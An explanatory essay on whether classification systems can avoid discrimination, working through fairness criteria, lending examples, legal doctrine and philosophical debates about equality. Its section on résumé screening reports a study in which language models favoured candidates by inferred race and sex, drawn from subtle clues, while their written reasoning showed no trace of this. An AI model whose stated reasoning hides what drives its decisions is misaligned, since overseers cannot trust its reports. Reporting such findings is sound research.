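# Is a fully non-discriminatory classification system possible?

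## What does it mean for a classification system to discriminate?

A classification system uses recorded facts about people to sort them into categories or give them scores. Banks use such systems to decide who gets a loan, courts to estimate which defendants will reoffend, and doctors to judge who probably has a disease. Some are software trained on thousands of past cases; others are printed checklists or a loan officer's rules of thumb. Arguments about whether these systems can be fair go back at least to the American civil rights era. They revived in 2016, after the news site ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool that many US courts use to predict reoffending, wrongly marked black defendants as high-risk far more often than white ones. That dispute raises the more general question of whether any system that classifies people could be completely free of discrimination.

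### Two senses of the word

To discriminate can mean simply to tell things apart, and any useful classifier (a rule that assigns each person to a category, such as "approve" or "refuse") discriminates in this sense. In its moral sense, the word means to disadvantage people wrongfully because of the group they belong to. In *Wrongful Discrimination*, the philosopher Lippert-Rasmussen (2025) makes a similar distinction. He calls mere differentiation "generic discrimination" and holds that it is not wrongful. Group discrimination, which he defines as differentiating between people because they belong to different socially salient groups, is often wrongful. A group is socially salient when belonging to it shapes how people deal with one another across many parts of life, as is true of sex, race and religion but not of star signs.

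The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* entry starts from a simple definition of discrimination in the moral sense: an act discriminates against someone if it disadvantages them because of some trait they have. This leaves open whether the act is wrong, so "permissible discrimination" is not a contradiction. Anyone who thinks a particular case is wrong has to say why, for instance by pointing to harm or disrespect.

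Lippert-Rasmussen has also offered a stricter definition, meant to pick out the cases that are wrong at least on their face, and Loi and Heitz (2022) use it in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* to judge statistical measures of fairness. Roughly, the decision-maker must believe that one person belongs to a socially salient group and another does not, and must treat the first person worse because of that membership. The definition also requires either that acts of this type leave the group worse off relative to others when many people commit them, or that the decision-maker acts from animosity or from a belief that the group's members are inferior or should be kept apart. Without this last condition, Loi and Heitz note, heterosexual people would count as discriminating merely by choosing partners of the opposite sex.

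Much of the difficulty in deciding whether a classification system discriminates comes from the words "because of", as in "because of sex". In an example from the encyclopedia entry, an employer fires everyone shorter than 5 feet 10 inches. More women than men lose their jobs, though the employer may never have thought about sex. The policy does not discriminate against women if "because of" refers to the employer's motives, but it does if the phrase refers to what causally explains the disadvantage, since women are on average shorter. Philosophers call discrimination in the causal sense indirect, and call it direct when the decision-maker has the person's sex or race in mind. Height is a proxy here, meaning a permitted feature that carries information about a protected characteristic. Protected characteristics are features, such as race or sex, on which law or morality restricts differential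 treatment, though what qualifies a feature for protection is disputed. A scoring formula has no motives, although the people who build and use it do, so a charge of discrimination against the formula itself usually has to rest on the causal reading.

A classification system that doesn't distinguish between people treats all groups alike, but it is useless. Because reasonable tests of equal treatment conflict, a system that does distinguish between people seems bound to fail at least one of them unless it never makes a mistake.

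In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) came close to the second half of this dilemma. They concluded that, outside narrow cases, any assignment of risk scores is open to natural criticisms of bias, whether an algorithm or a system of human decision-makers assigns the scores. The force of the dilemma depends on the tests, which require some technical setup to state.

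### Features, scores and thresholds

A feature is one recorded fact about a person, such as income or the number of missed payments. Kleinberg and colleagues call a person's whole list of features a feature vector. The system cannot distinguish two people with the same vector, even if they differ in ways nobody recorded, and most errors come from this limitation. For example, if eight of ten applicants with identical records would repay a loan and two would not, no rule based only on those records can separate them.

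Many systems first turn the features into a score, a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how likely a person is to have the property the system predicts. The textbook chapter *Classification*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes the ideal score as a kind of lookup table. If a system predicts diabetes from height and weight alone, the ideal score for someone who is 1.76 metres tall and weighs 68 kilograms is the share of people of that height and weight who have the disease. Such a score describes a group of people and does not establish whether a particular person in it has the disease.

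A threshold then converts the score into a decision. The bank lends to applicants at or above some cut-off and refuses the rest. The best cut-off depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. Suppose a good loan earns the bank 1 unit and a bad one loses it 3. Lending to someone who repays with probability p earns p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3 on average, which is positive only when p is above 0.75. If a bad loan lost only 1 unit, the cut-off would fall to 0.5.

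Here, "positive" means that the applicant would repay, and the bank predicts positive when it lends. A true positive is an approved applicant who repays, and a false positive is an approved applicant who defaults. A false negative is a rejected applicant who would have repaid, and a true negative is a rejected applicant who would have defaulted. Analysts who predict default instead often label defaulters positive, which swaps the names of the two errors. A group's base rate is the share of its members who would repay, whether or not the bank lends to them.

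Suppose a bank receives 100 loan applicants from each of two groups, A and B. In A, 50 of them would repay a loan, and in B, 35 would, so the base rates are 50% and 35%. The bank gives each applicant a score of either 0.8 or 0.2 and lends to those who score 0.8.

| | Would repay | Would not repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, score 0.8 (bank lends) | 40 true positives | 10 false positives | 50 |
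| Group A, score 0.2 (bank refuses) | 10 false negatives | 40 true negatives | 50 |
| Group B, score 0.8 (bank lends) | 20 true positives | 5 false positives | 25 |
| Group B, score 0.2 (bank refuses) | 15 false negatives | 60 true negatives | 75 |

A real bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it could only guess at the second and fourth rows of the table. The example also leaves open why fewer people in B would repay. The reason might be chance, or a long history of exclusion from good jobs. Which it is could matter a great deal morally, but it doesn't change the arithmetic.

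### Four statistical tests of equal treatment

Researchers have proposed dozens of statistical criteria for non-discrimination. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan sort them into three families. The first compares how often each group gets the favourable decision. The second compares how often the system errs in each group among people with the same true outcome. The third compares the true outcomes of people in each group who received the same score or decision. Four criteria from these families matter most.

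D = 1 means the bank approves an applicant, Y = 1 means the applicant would repay, S is the applicant's score and G is the applicant's group. P(D = 1 | G = A) is the probability that the bank approves a member of group A, where the vertical bar means "among those with".

Demographic parity requires that each group receive the favourable decision at the same rate:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

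This test addresses the complaint "people in my group get fewer loans than people in yours". The bank approves 50% of the 100 applicants in A and 25% of the 100 in B, so it fails by a wide margin.

Demographic parity does not depend on who would repay. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) objected in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that a bank could therefore satisfy it by approving the same percentage of each group, even if it chose carefully in A and carelessly in B. They also objected that a bank that knew exactly who would repay would fail, because in the example it would approve 50 people in A and 35 in B. They thought it odd to call a predictor discriminatory when it simply matches the facts.

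Their alternative was equalized odds, which compares like with like. Among people who would repay, approval must be equally likely in both groups, and the same must hold among people who would not:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

This criterion addresses the complaint of a creditworthy applicant whom the bank turns away: "I would have repaid, and you make that mistake more often with my group than with the other group." Hardt and colleagues also defined a weaker version, equal opportunity, which keeps only the first equation.

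Equalized odds means equal false negative rates and equal false positive rates. The false negative rate is the number of false negatives divided by everyone who would repay, and the false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by everyone who would not. The denominators are easy to mix up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry divides the false positives by everyone the system predicted positive, which gives a different quantity that belongs with a different criterion.

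That criterion is predictive parity. It starts from the decision and looks forward to the outcome, where equalized odds starts from the outcome and looks back:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

The share of approved applicants who repay must be the same in each group. This requirement addresses the complaint that the bank approves worse risks in one group, which makes approval weaker evidence of creditworthiness for that group's members. The bank passes because 80% of approved applicants repay in both groups (40 of 50 in A and 20 of 25 in B).

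Calibration within groups applies to the score itself, before anyone sets a threshold. In each group, of the people given score s, a share s must really have the property:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) = s, for every score s

The complaint here is that the same score stands for one level of risk in A and another in B. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if 0.8 meant an 80% chance of repayment in one group and 60% in the other, a loan officer who knew this would have a clear incentive to treat applicants with identical scores differently according to their group. Loan officers at the bank in the example have no such incentive. Of those who score 0.8, 80% repay in both groups, and of those who score 0.2, 20% would repay in both groups (10 of 50 in A and 15 of 75 in B).

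Accuracy has to be checked within groups because a score can be right overall but wrong for each group. Loi and Heitz imagine 100 released prisoners with a reoffending score of 0.8, of whom 80 reoffend, so the score is exactly right for the 100 as a whole. But suppose that 81 of the prisoners are men and 80 of those men reoffend. Then none of the 19 women reoffends, and the score is too low for the men and far too high for the women.

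Calibration and predictive parity coincide in the lending example, but they don't always. Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a calibrated score with only two values also satisfies predictive parity, but one with more values may not. Suppose the bank lent to everyone with a score of 0.6 or 0.9. If 90% of approved applicants in A scored 0.9 and 90% in B scored 0.6, then 87% of approved borrowers in A would repay and 63% in B, even though every score was perfectly calibrated in both groups.

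### Two legal categories

American lawyers also distinguish disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that burdens one protected group more than another without adequate justification.

If A and B are racial groups, and the bank neither uses race nor chose its features with race in mind, it has a good answer to a charge of disparate treatment. A charge of disparate impact is harder to judge. The closest statistical criterion is demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues discuss a looser form of it, modelled on the 80% rule, a rule of thumb that the lower approval rate should be at least 80% of the higher one. The bank falls short of this, since its ratio is 25 to 50, or half. But a gap in approval rates does not settle the claim, because the bank may try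 to justify its approval rule, and it would certainly point out that its approved borrowers repay equally often in both groups.

It is now uncertain whether lenders in the US can be sued for disparate impact at all. On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer finance, issued a final rule on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main US statute against discrimination in credit. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page, the bureau removed the "effects test" from its regulation and declared that the act does not recognize disparate-impact liability. The rule had an effective date of July 21. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), warned that courts might not share the bureau's interpretation. On October 29, the National Urban League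 and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued in federal court to challenge the rule. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from one of the organisations representing the plaintiffs, says they want to restore a longstanding ban on lending practices that have discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification.

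## Can a system classify people without drawing any distinctions between groups?

A system that draws no distinctions between groups passes some tests of equal treatment, but for reasons that have little to do with fairness. It could give everyone the same result or assign results at random, so that nothing about a person affects what they get. It could also sort people without recognising any groups among them, so that nobody can say that one group fares worse than another.

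### When nobody records the groups

The statistical criteria compare groups, so they presuppose a partition, which divides the whole population into groups that do not overlap. Suppose the bank in the lending example recognised only one group, "applicants". Demographic parity would then require only that applicants get loans at the same rate as applicants. It would hold vacuously, as would equalized odds and predictive parity, because there would be no second group to compare. Only calibration could still fail, since the scores would have to be right for applicants as a whole.

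The bank would still turn away 75 of the 100 applicants in B and 50 of the 100 in A, but it would have no way of knowing how many it had rejected from each group.

France comes fairly close to drawing no distinctions between racial groups. Article 1 of its constitution guarantees equality before the law without distinction of origin, race or religion. In November 2007 the Conseil constitutionnel, the constitutional court, struck down a provision for studies that would have revealed people's ethnic origins. According to *Faut-il élaborer des statistiques ethniques*, a page from the French government's public information service, Vie publique, the court held that studies of discrimination may use objective data but may not rest on ethnic origin or race. Without such data, it is hard to show in official figures that lenders refuse one ethnic group twice as often as another. Sabbagh's *The Collection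 of Ethnoracial Statistics* describes how the CRAN, an umbrella organisation of black associations founded in 2005, campaigned for ethnic statistics to make discrimination easier to measure. Blum and Guérin-Pace (2008) opposed using ethnic categories for this, arguing that discrimination is a complex process that does not reduce to the victim's appearance.

A 1978 data-protection law allows exceptions to the French ban, although a photo caption in The Wall Street Journal's *The political taboo tearing France apart* (2026) calls it illegal for the state to collect statistics on race, ethnicity and religion. *Un rapport consensuel sur les statistiques ethniques*, an article reposted by CCME, a Moroccan council for citizens abroad, explains that the conditions include individual consent, anonymity and a public interest, and that a growing number of official surveys have met them. The court ruled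 out a fixed set of ethnic and racial categories on the American or British model.

Researchers can also find a disparity without looking up anyone's ethnicity. In 2021 the French labour ministry's research office published a hiring test, which the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) describes in *Le Pen Says "France Is the Least Racially Discriminatory Country in the World"* (2026). The applicants had similar qualifications and work histories, but recruiters were on average 31.5% less likely to contact those with North African names. The researchers needed no official register of ethnic groups because they created the categories themselves by choosing the names, and the recruiters evidently had categories of their own. Keeping groups out of the records makes a disparity harder to state, but it doesn't stop people from treating the groups differently.

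### Constant rules and lotteries

A constant classifier, which gives everyone the same result, and a pure lottery, which gives everyone the same chance, are more serious attempts at equality. Suppose the bank ignores its scores and approves all of the same 200 applicants, refuses them all, or draws lots so that each has a 40% chance of a loan. As before, a good loan earns the bank 1 unit and a bad one loses it 3. The lottery figures are averages over many draws.

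| | Approve everyone | Refuse everyone | 40% lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate in A and B | 100% and 100% | 0% and 0% | 40% and 40% |
| Approval rate among those who would repay | 100% and 100% | 0% and 0% | 40% and 40% |
| Approval rate among those who would not repay | 100% and 100% | 0% and 0% | 40% and 40% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 50% and 35% | no approved applicants | 50% and 35% |
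| Bank's profit | −260 | 0 | −104 |

All three rules satisfy demographic parity and equalized odds. Their decisions don't depend on who the applicant is, so the approval rate is the same among all applicants, members of B, and members of B who would repay.

That same indifference makes predictive parity fail. If approval carries no information about an applicant, the approved applicants in each group repay as often as the group as a whole:

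P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | G = A) = 50%

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B) = P(Y = 1 | G = B) = 35%

Any constant rule or lottery that makes some loans will violate predictive parity whenever the base rates differ, because each group's repayment rate among approved borrowers is just its base rate. Refusing everyone avoids the violation only because there are no approved borrowers to compare.

Calibration is no easier to satisfy. If the bank gives all 200 applicants the same score, the best choice is 0.425, because 85 of them would repay. But that score is too low for A and too high for B, and no single score can match both A's repayment rate of 0.5 and B's of 0.35. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that when the two groups have the same base rate, one score for everyone does satisfy calibration and their versions of equal error rates, but is not very informative.

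When base rates differ, a trivial way to calibrate a system is to score each person with their group's base rate, ignoring everything except group membership. Stewart (2022) notes this in *Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment*. (His theorem concerns error rates, which only a constant or perfect system can equalise across every possible grouping.) The bank would give everyone in A a score of 0.5 and everyone in B a score of 0.35. With a cut-off of 0.4, it would lend to all of A and none of B, which is blatant group discrimination. Stewart observes that an innocent person from a group with a high reoffending rate might well object to getting a higher risk score than an innocent person from another group.

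The bank can meet all four criteria despite unequal base rates, but only by refusing everyone in this example. This happens if it scores each applicant at their group's base rate and keeps its profitable cut-off of 0.75, which none of the 200 applicants reaches. Its scores are then calibrated, its approval and error rates are identical across groups, and predictive parity holds vacuously. Even perfect prediction would not meet all four criteria, since it fails demographic parity whenever base rates differ.

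Even identical results may not be equal treatment. In *Equality, Classifications, and Irrelevant Characteristics*, Farrell (1987) imagines an income tax of $2,000 a year for everyone. The rule draws no distinctions, but it takes all the income of someone who earns $2,000 and only 2% of the income of someone who earns $100,000. Similarly, if the bank approves everyone, 50 people in A and 65 in B default.

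Another limitation of the lottery is that it equalises chances but not outcomes. If each group has 100 applicants, each with a 40% chance of a loan, the number of winners in a group typically differs from 40 by about five, so one draw might give loans to 45 people in A and only 36 in B. The bank could guarantee 40 loans to each group by holding separate draws, but then it would have to know who belongs to which group.

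### The ugly duckling theorem

A system cannot sort people purely by how similar they are without deciding in advance which features matter. In 1969 the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that, without such a decision, everyone is equally similar to everyone else. His result is known as the ugly duckling theorem, after Hans Christian Andersen's story, because by his way of counting the cygnet resembles the ducklings as much as they resemble one another.

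The proof treats a property as the set of things that have it, and measures similarity by counting the sets to which two things both belong. Suppose that Ana and Ben are nurses who have never missed a payment, and that Carl is a builder who has defaulted on three loans. Three people can form 2³ = 8 sets:

- the empty set
- {Ana}, {Ben} and {Carl}
- {Ana, Ben}, {Ana, Carl} and {Ben, Carl}
- {Ana, Ben, Carl}

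Two of these sets contain both Ana and Ben, {Ana, Ben} and {Ana, Ben, Carl}. Two also contain both Ana and Carl, {Ana, Carl} and {Ana, Ben, Carl}, and two contain both Ben and Carl. So Ana has as much in common with Carl as with Ben.

The argument works for any number of people, n. A set that contains two particular people can either include or leave out each of the other n − 2, so there are 2^(n−2) such sets. This number is the same for every pair. Among ten people, for example, every pair shares 256 of the 1,024 possible sets.

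The theorem shows that similarity depends on weighting some features above others. One could object that {Ana, Carl} is not a real property, since it might correspond to "lives on an even-numbered street", or to nothing that anyone would bother to name. If the bank counts only sensible properties, such as having a steady job or a clean payment history, Ana again resembles Ben. But choosing those properties already gives them more weight than others, and different weights give different results. If the bank looked only at age and postcode, Ana might be more like Carl.

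Some weightings are still better than others. A bank can check its past loans to see which features predict repayment, and payment history will presumably do better than house numbers. The theorem also does not imply that choosing features is morally suspect. "Bias" here means any preference for some features over others, and the proof does not involve social groups or harm. But the theorem does rule out the defence that a system merely puts similar people together without human judgement, because someone has to decide which similarities count.

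### Treating like cases alike

American constitutional lawyers had already run into a version of this problem. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to deny anyone "the equal protection of the laws", but laws constantly treat people differently, as when a drunk-driving law singles out drunk drivers. The reference article *Equal Protection of the Laws* credits Joseph Tussman and Jacobus tenBroek with showing in 1949 that a ban on all inequality would amount to a ban on legislation.

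Farrell describes Tussman and tenBroek's attempt to explain the usual formula that the law must treat "similarly situated" people similarly. All members of a class share the trait that defines it, so being similarly situated must mean more than sharing that trait. Tussman and tenBroek concluded that people are similarly situated only in relation to a purpose, and that a reasonable classification includes everyone who is similarly situated with respect to the law's purpose. For example, Russian speakers may belong together when a school assigns students to language courses, but not when it assigns them to mathematics courses.

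This answer depends entirely on the purpose of the classification. In 1955 Virginia's highest court upheld a ban on interracial marriage, reasoning that if preserving "racial integrity" was a legal aim, a racial classification was the only way to achieve it. The classification fit its purpose perfectly. Farrell argues that the purpose itself was wrong, and that this could not be found by testing the fit.

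In *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982), the legal scholar Peter Westen argued that the principle of treating likes alike has no content of its own. Burton (1982), in *Comment on "Empty Ideas"*, lays out his reasoning step by step:

1. "Alike" cannot mean alike in every respect. No two people are, so the principle would apply to nobody.
2. It cannot mean alike in some respect either. Any two people are, so the principle would require the same treatment for everyone.
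3. It must therefore mean alike in a respect that matters morally.
4. But to know which respects matter, one already needs a rule about how to treat people who have certain traits.
5. Once there is such a rule, treating likes alike just means following it, and the word "equality" adds nothing.

Westen concluded that lawyers and philosophers should give up the rhetoric of equality because it is superfluous and confusing. In the bank example, his argument would mean that "treat equally creditworthy applicants equally" adds nothing to "lend to creditworthy applicants". The real dispute is over whether creditworthiness should decide who gets a loan.

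Chemerinsky, in *In Defense of Equality* (1983), replied that Westen had shown only that equality is insufficient by itself, which is obvious, and not that it is meaningless. He argued that we still need the idea because no other concept conveys that it matters when people are treated differently. The legal scholar Kent Greenawalt, who also replied in 1983, distinguished the formal principle that likes should be treated alike from substantive principles of equality, such as "racial differences should be considered irrelevant". A substantive principle has content because it specifies which likenesses count. Westen did not regard such principles as principles of equality, so part of the disagreement is about what to call them. In his reply, *The Meaning of Equality in Law, Science, Math, and Morals* (1983), he maintained that the emptiness is inherent in the meaning of the word "equality".

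Burton raised a different objection, that rules are empty in the same way as equality. Suppose protesters hang a governor in effigy. Whether the right to free speech protects them depends on whether the act is more like making a speech or more like attacking the governor, and judges can't determine this from the words "freedom of speech". They have to compare the case with others and treat relevantly similar ones alike. If Westen's method is a reason to discard equality, it is also a reason to discard rules, which Burton took as a sign that the method proves too much.

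I find the most useful reply

 to be that of Waldron (1991), in *The Substance of Equality*, a review of a later book by Westen. Waldron agreed that many disputes about equality are really disputes about which rule to apply. When a police force requires recruits to be above a certain height, for example, the question is whether it needs tall officers. But people also have to argue about which rule to choose, and here he thought equality had work to do. If someone defended the height rule because it affirms masculine values, one could object that this justification considers only men's interests, when a public body owes equal concern to everyone. Equal concern is a contested idea and will not always single out one rule, but it excludes some.

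### From telling people apart to wronging them

The trivial half of the dilemma is the claim that any useful system discriminates. This is true and harmless if "discriminates" only means "draws distinctions", but it does not follow that every useful system discriminates in the moral sense. A bank that turns down people with large unpaid debts disadvantages them because of a trait, but debtors are not a socially salient group in Lippert-Rasmussen's sense, and the bank has an obvious reason for caution. Showing that the bank acts wrongly would require a further premise about which distinctions are wrong, and neither Watanabe's theorem nor the observation that all laws classify provides one.

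The argument is more serious when traits are unevenly distributed between groups. If large debts are more common in B than in A, a rule about debts will also produce different approval rates for the two groups. But that difference comes from the uneven distribution of debts, not from classification itself. If large debts were equally common in both groups, the same rule would still distinguish between individuals but would produce the same approval rate for A and B.

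A lottery avoids the accusation of discrimination, since nobody loses because of their group. Whether this kind of equality is worth having is a practical question, because a theorem shows that in many cases only a lottery satisfies one causal definition of fairness. Waldron discusses the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's example of a parent who has one dose of medicine and two sick children, one dying and the other merely uncomfortable. Tossing a coin would give the children equal chances, but it would not show equal concern for them. Westen responded that Dworkin simply prefers one rule, "give medicine according to need", to another. Waldron thought this correct but superficial, because the rule about need may be easier to justify to both children as an expression of equal concern.

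The bank's lottery is open to a similar complaint. Among people who would have repaid, the original rule refused 10 in A and 15 in B, while the 40% lottery refuses, on average, 30 in A and 21 in B. The false negative rates become equal because creditworthy applicants in both groups do worse. Waldron quotes a case from the philosopher William Frankena in which a ruler boils his subjects in oil and then jumps in himself. The ruler treats everyone equally, but his action is plainly unjust.

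Lotteries make more sense when people's claims are equal, or when nobody can tell them apart. In the earlier case of ten applicants with identical records, eight of whom would repay, suppose the bank can fund only five loans. Drawing lots gives each applicant the same chance, and nothing in the records gives any loser a stronger claim than a winner. But drawing lots among all 200 applicants would require the bank to ignore evidence that some are much more likely to repay than others.

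## Does hiding group membership from a system stop it discriminating?

A group-blind system does not receive the protected characteristic as an input. A bank using one to assess loan applicants would still consider income and past loans, but not race or sex. This is probably most people's first idea of how to make a classifier fair. It discards much less information than a lottery, which treats groups alike by ignoring everything about the applicants.

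### The case for blindness

If a bank's formula for scoring loan applicants does not use sex, it cannot give a man and a woman with otherwise identical records different scores. Leaving sex out also gives the bank a good defence against a charge of disparate treatment, though not a complete one, because US law also forbids choosing a neutral rule as a cover for discrimination. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) gives the example of literacy tests for voters.

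Blindness is also easy to check, because an inspector only has to read the list of inputs. To test for equalized odds, the inspector must know each applicant's group and whether they would have repaid, and the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

Hiding group membership sometimes prevents discrimination. Without names on the applications, the recruiters in the French hiring test would have had little left to discriminate on, because the researchers had deliberately made the name the main difference between them. But real applications contain many other clues to group membership.

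### How other features reveal the group

Suppose that groups A and B are equally large, and that the bank records several yes-or-no facts, such as whether someone lives south of the river or has an account with a particular phone company. Each fact is true of 70% of people in B and 30% of people in A. Any one of these facts is weak evidence of someone's group. Someone who uses a single fact to guess, choosing "B" for yes and "A" for no, will be wrong 30% of the time.

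The evidence adds up, however. If the facts are independent of one another within each group, each yes multiplies the odds that a person belongs to B by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. After three yeses the odds are 2.33³, or roughly 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 93%. Not everyone gives three matching answers, but even a crude rule that goes with the majority of the answers soon becomes accurate:

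| Number of facts | Share of people placed in the right group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 3 | 78% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 25 | 98% |

Real features overlap. For example, people who live in the same district often went to the same schools. So 25 real features would reveal less about group membership than 25 independent ones, but a lender may have hundreds.

A model can use information about group membership without anyone intending it to. Training picks out whichever features predict the outcome in the data. If that outcome is a past decision that depended on race, features that correlate with race will predict it.

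For example, suppose 100 applicants from each group all have the same income and are equally likely to repay. In the past, prejudiced loan officers approved 90% of applicants in A and 50% in B in every district. The bank now trains a group-blind model to predict the officers' decisions from income and district.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants from A | 80 | 20 |
| Applicants from B | 20 | 80 |
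| Approved by the officers | 72 + 10 = 82 | 18 + 40 = 58 |

Income is the same for everyone, so only district can affect the score. The model gives northerners a score of 0.82 and southerners 0.58. If the bank approves everyone above 0.7, it approves everyone in the north and nobody in the south. That is 80% of A and 20% of B. The officers' prejudice produced a gap of 40 percentage points, and the blind model widens it to 60. The 20 people in A who live in the south are also refused.

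The size of the gap depends on how the bank uses the scores. If it approved 82% of northerners and 58% of southerners at random, it would approve about 77% of A and 63% of B. The gap would be smaller than the officers' but would not disappear.

The bank could avoid the problem in this example by training the model to predict repayment instead of past approvals. District has nothing to do with repayment here, so the model would learn to ignore it. In practice, the bank has repayment records only for people its officers approved. If people in B really do repay less often, district will help predict both group and repayment. Removing district would then make the model less accurate, and whether the bank should tolerate such a proxy is partly a moral question.

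### Testing how much the features give away

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, proposed a test for proxies that doesn't require access to the system. In their example, Alice makes decisions with a secret algorithm and says she uses only permitted features. Bob checks whether her algorithm could have a disparate impact by trying to predict each person's group from those features. If he can't, no rule Alice builds from them can treat the groups very differently.

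Bob measures his success by the balanced error rate (BER), which is the average of the share of A that he wrongly places in B and the share of B that he wrongly places in A. Ordinary accuracy would mislead him, because if 95% of applicants belonged to A, he could be right 95% of the time by always guessing "A". His BER would then be 50%, the same as for tossing a coin. In the example of the two districts, guessing "A" for northerners and "B" for southerners gives a BER of 20%.

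Feldman and colleagues connected this measure to the 80% rule. Suppose Alice approves a share β of group B and breaches the rule, so that she approves at least 1.25β of A. Bob can then use her decisions as guesses, "A" for everyone she approves and "B" for everyone she refuses. He misplaces a share β of B and at most 1 − 1.25β of A, so

BER ≤ (β + 1 − 1.25β) / 2 = 1/2 − β/8

If the best predictor of group membership has a BER above 1/2 − β/8, then no rule that uses these features and approves a share β of B can violate the 80% rule. When β is 40%, the threshold is 45%, so Bob can clear the features only if they are nearly useless for guessing the group. Failing the test means only that someone could use these features to build a rule with a disparate impact, such as "approve the north". Alice may not have done so.

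The test is weakest when Alice approves few people in B. If she approves 4% of B and 5% of A, the threshold is an error rate of 49.5%, which Bob can hardly distinguish from the 50% he would get by guessing. Feldman and colleagues noticed that a company could exploit this by interviewing many applicants from the protected group without hiring them, which lowers the group's approval rate.

"Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact" reports trials of the test on 1,000 German credit records, 48,842 income records and the exam results of 118 firefighters. For each data set, and for versions altered to hide the group, it compares how accurately group membership could be predicted with the ratio of the groups' selection rates under three standard classifiers. When the prediction's balanced error rate (BER) was above the test's threshold, the ratio was at least 0.8, apart from a few cases very close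 to the threshold. The test needs a good predictor, because a poor one might miss a pattern that the classifier being tested finds.

### Training with the group and deciding without it

Some computer scientists hoped to get equal outcomes from a blind system by using group membership only during training. For example, the training procedure uses everyone's sex to adjust the model until men and women get similar results. The finished model then makes decisions without being given anyone's sex. Lipton and colleagues call such methods disparate learning processes and argue that they indirectly reintroduce differential treatment.

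The argument is simplest when the other features fully reveal the group. Suppose the bank wants to use a rule f(x, z), where x is the applicant's recorded features and z is their group. If some calculation g recovers the group from the features, so that z = g(x), the bank can use f(x, g(x)) instead. This rule makes the same decisions without taking z as an input. Lipton and colleagues conclude that it should be no less legally suspect than the original.

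The features usually reveal group membership only in part, so the method also gets some people's group wrong. Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job applicants, half of them women. The men averaged 11 years of experience and the women 5, and past hiring had depended on experience alone. The data also included hair length, which was irrelevant to the job but tended to be greater for women. The researchers then applied a published training method designed to equalise hiring rates.

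The method nearly succeeded by rewarding long hair. Several women with more than 12 years of experience lost jobs they would have got under the old rule, because their hair was short. Some long-haired men with less experience gained.

Hair length is unlikely to be used in a real hiring model, so Lipton and colleagues also looked at about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science at a large US university. Men and women had almost identical admission rates. To simulate past bias, the researchers changed the records of a quarter of the admitted women to "rejected". A model predicting sex from the remaining features, such as country and area of interest, scored only 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Even so, the adjustment tended to take places from students who looked male on paper and give them to students who looked female. Of the 43 students who lost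 a place as a result, 5 were women.

The alternative is to use group membership openly, with a separate cut-off for each group. Lipton and colleagues proved that no rule with the same two approval rates is more accurate. If a bank must approve a quarter of each group, it does best by approving the quarter most likely to repay. Any other rule with the same rates replaces someone more likely to repay with someone less likely. A rule that ignores group membership can match this accuracy only by making the same decisions.

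In the admissions data, the women's admission rate was 71.4% of the men's before any adjustment. The blind method could raise this to 77.6% at most. Separate cut-offs raised it to 78.3% with the same accuracy, and could raise it to nearly 100% for a further loss of less than one percentage point of accuracy. On five public data sets, covering subjects such as income and credit card default, separate cut-offs brought the ratio to about 100% in four cases without being less accurate than the blind method, which reached about 100% in one.

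These figures measure accuracy against the recorded outcomes. In the admissions data those outcomes were deliberately biased, so higher accuracy there partly means closer agreement with prejudiced decisions. The harm to women with short hair is a more serious problem for the blind method, because they were among the people it was supposed to help. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds that using such a method also affects people's incentives and may worsen the injustice it is meant to correct.

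### Language models and résumés

A lender can at least list the inputs to its formula, but when a language model reads a résumé, every word is an input. Deleting the line for sex or race therefore removes very little of the information about either. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had several commercial and open models decide which candidates to interview, and varied the race and sex that the candidates' names suggested.

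In simple tests, instructing the models not to discriminate prevented a disparity in interview rates. Once the researchers added realistic details, such as a company description and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%. The models favoured black candidates over white ones and women over men, the reverse of the bias most people worry about.

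Removing candidates' names did not solve the problem, because the models could also infer group membership from subtler clues such as college affiliations. Their written reasoning showed no sign of this, so someone who read only the inputs and the reasoning would have found nothing wrong. Altering the models' internal representations of race and sex worked better, but it required locating them first.

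### Why removing a disparity usually requires knowing the group

In the original lending example, half of the applicants in A but only a quarter of those in B score 0.8, and the rest score 0.2. Suppose the bank now wants equal approval rates but sees only the scores. It can choose p, the chance of a loan for someone who scores 0.8, and q, the chance for someone who scores 0.2:

approval rate in A = 0.5p + 0.5q

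approval rate in B = 0.25p + 0.75q

The difference is 0.25(p − q), which is zero only when p equals q. Otherwise, a bank that sees only the scores must ignore them and approve applicants at random to equalise approval rates.

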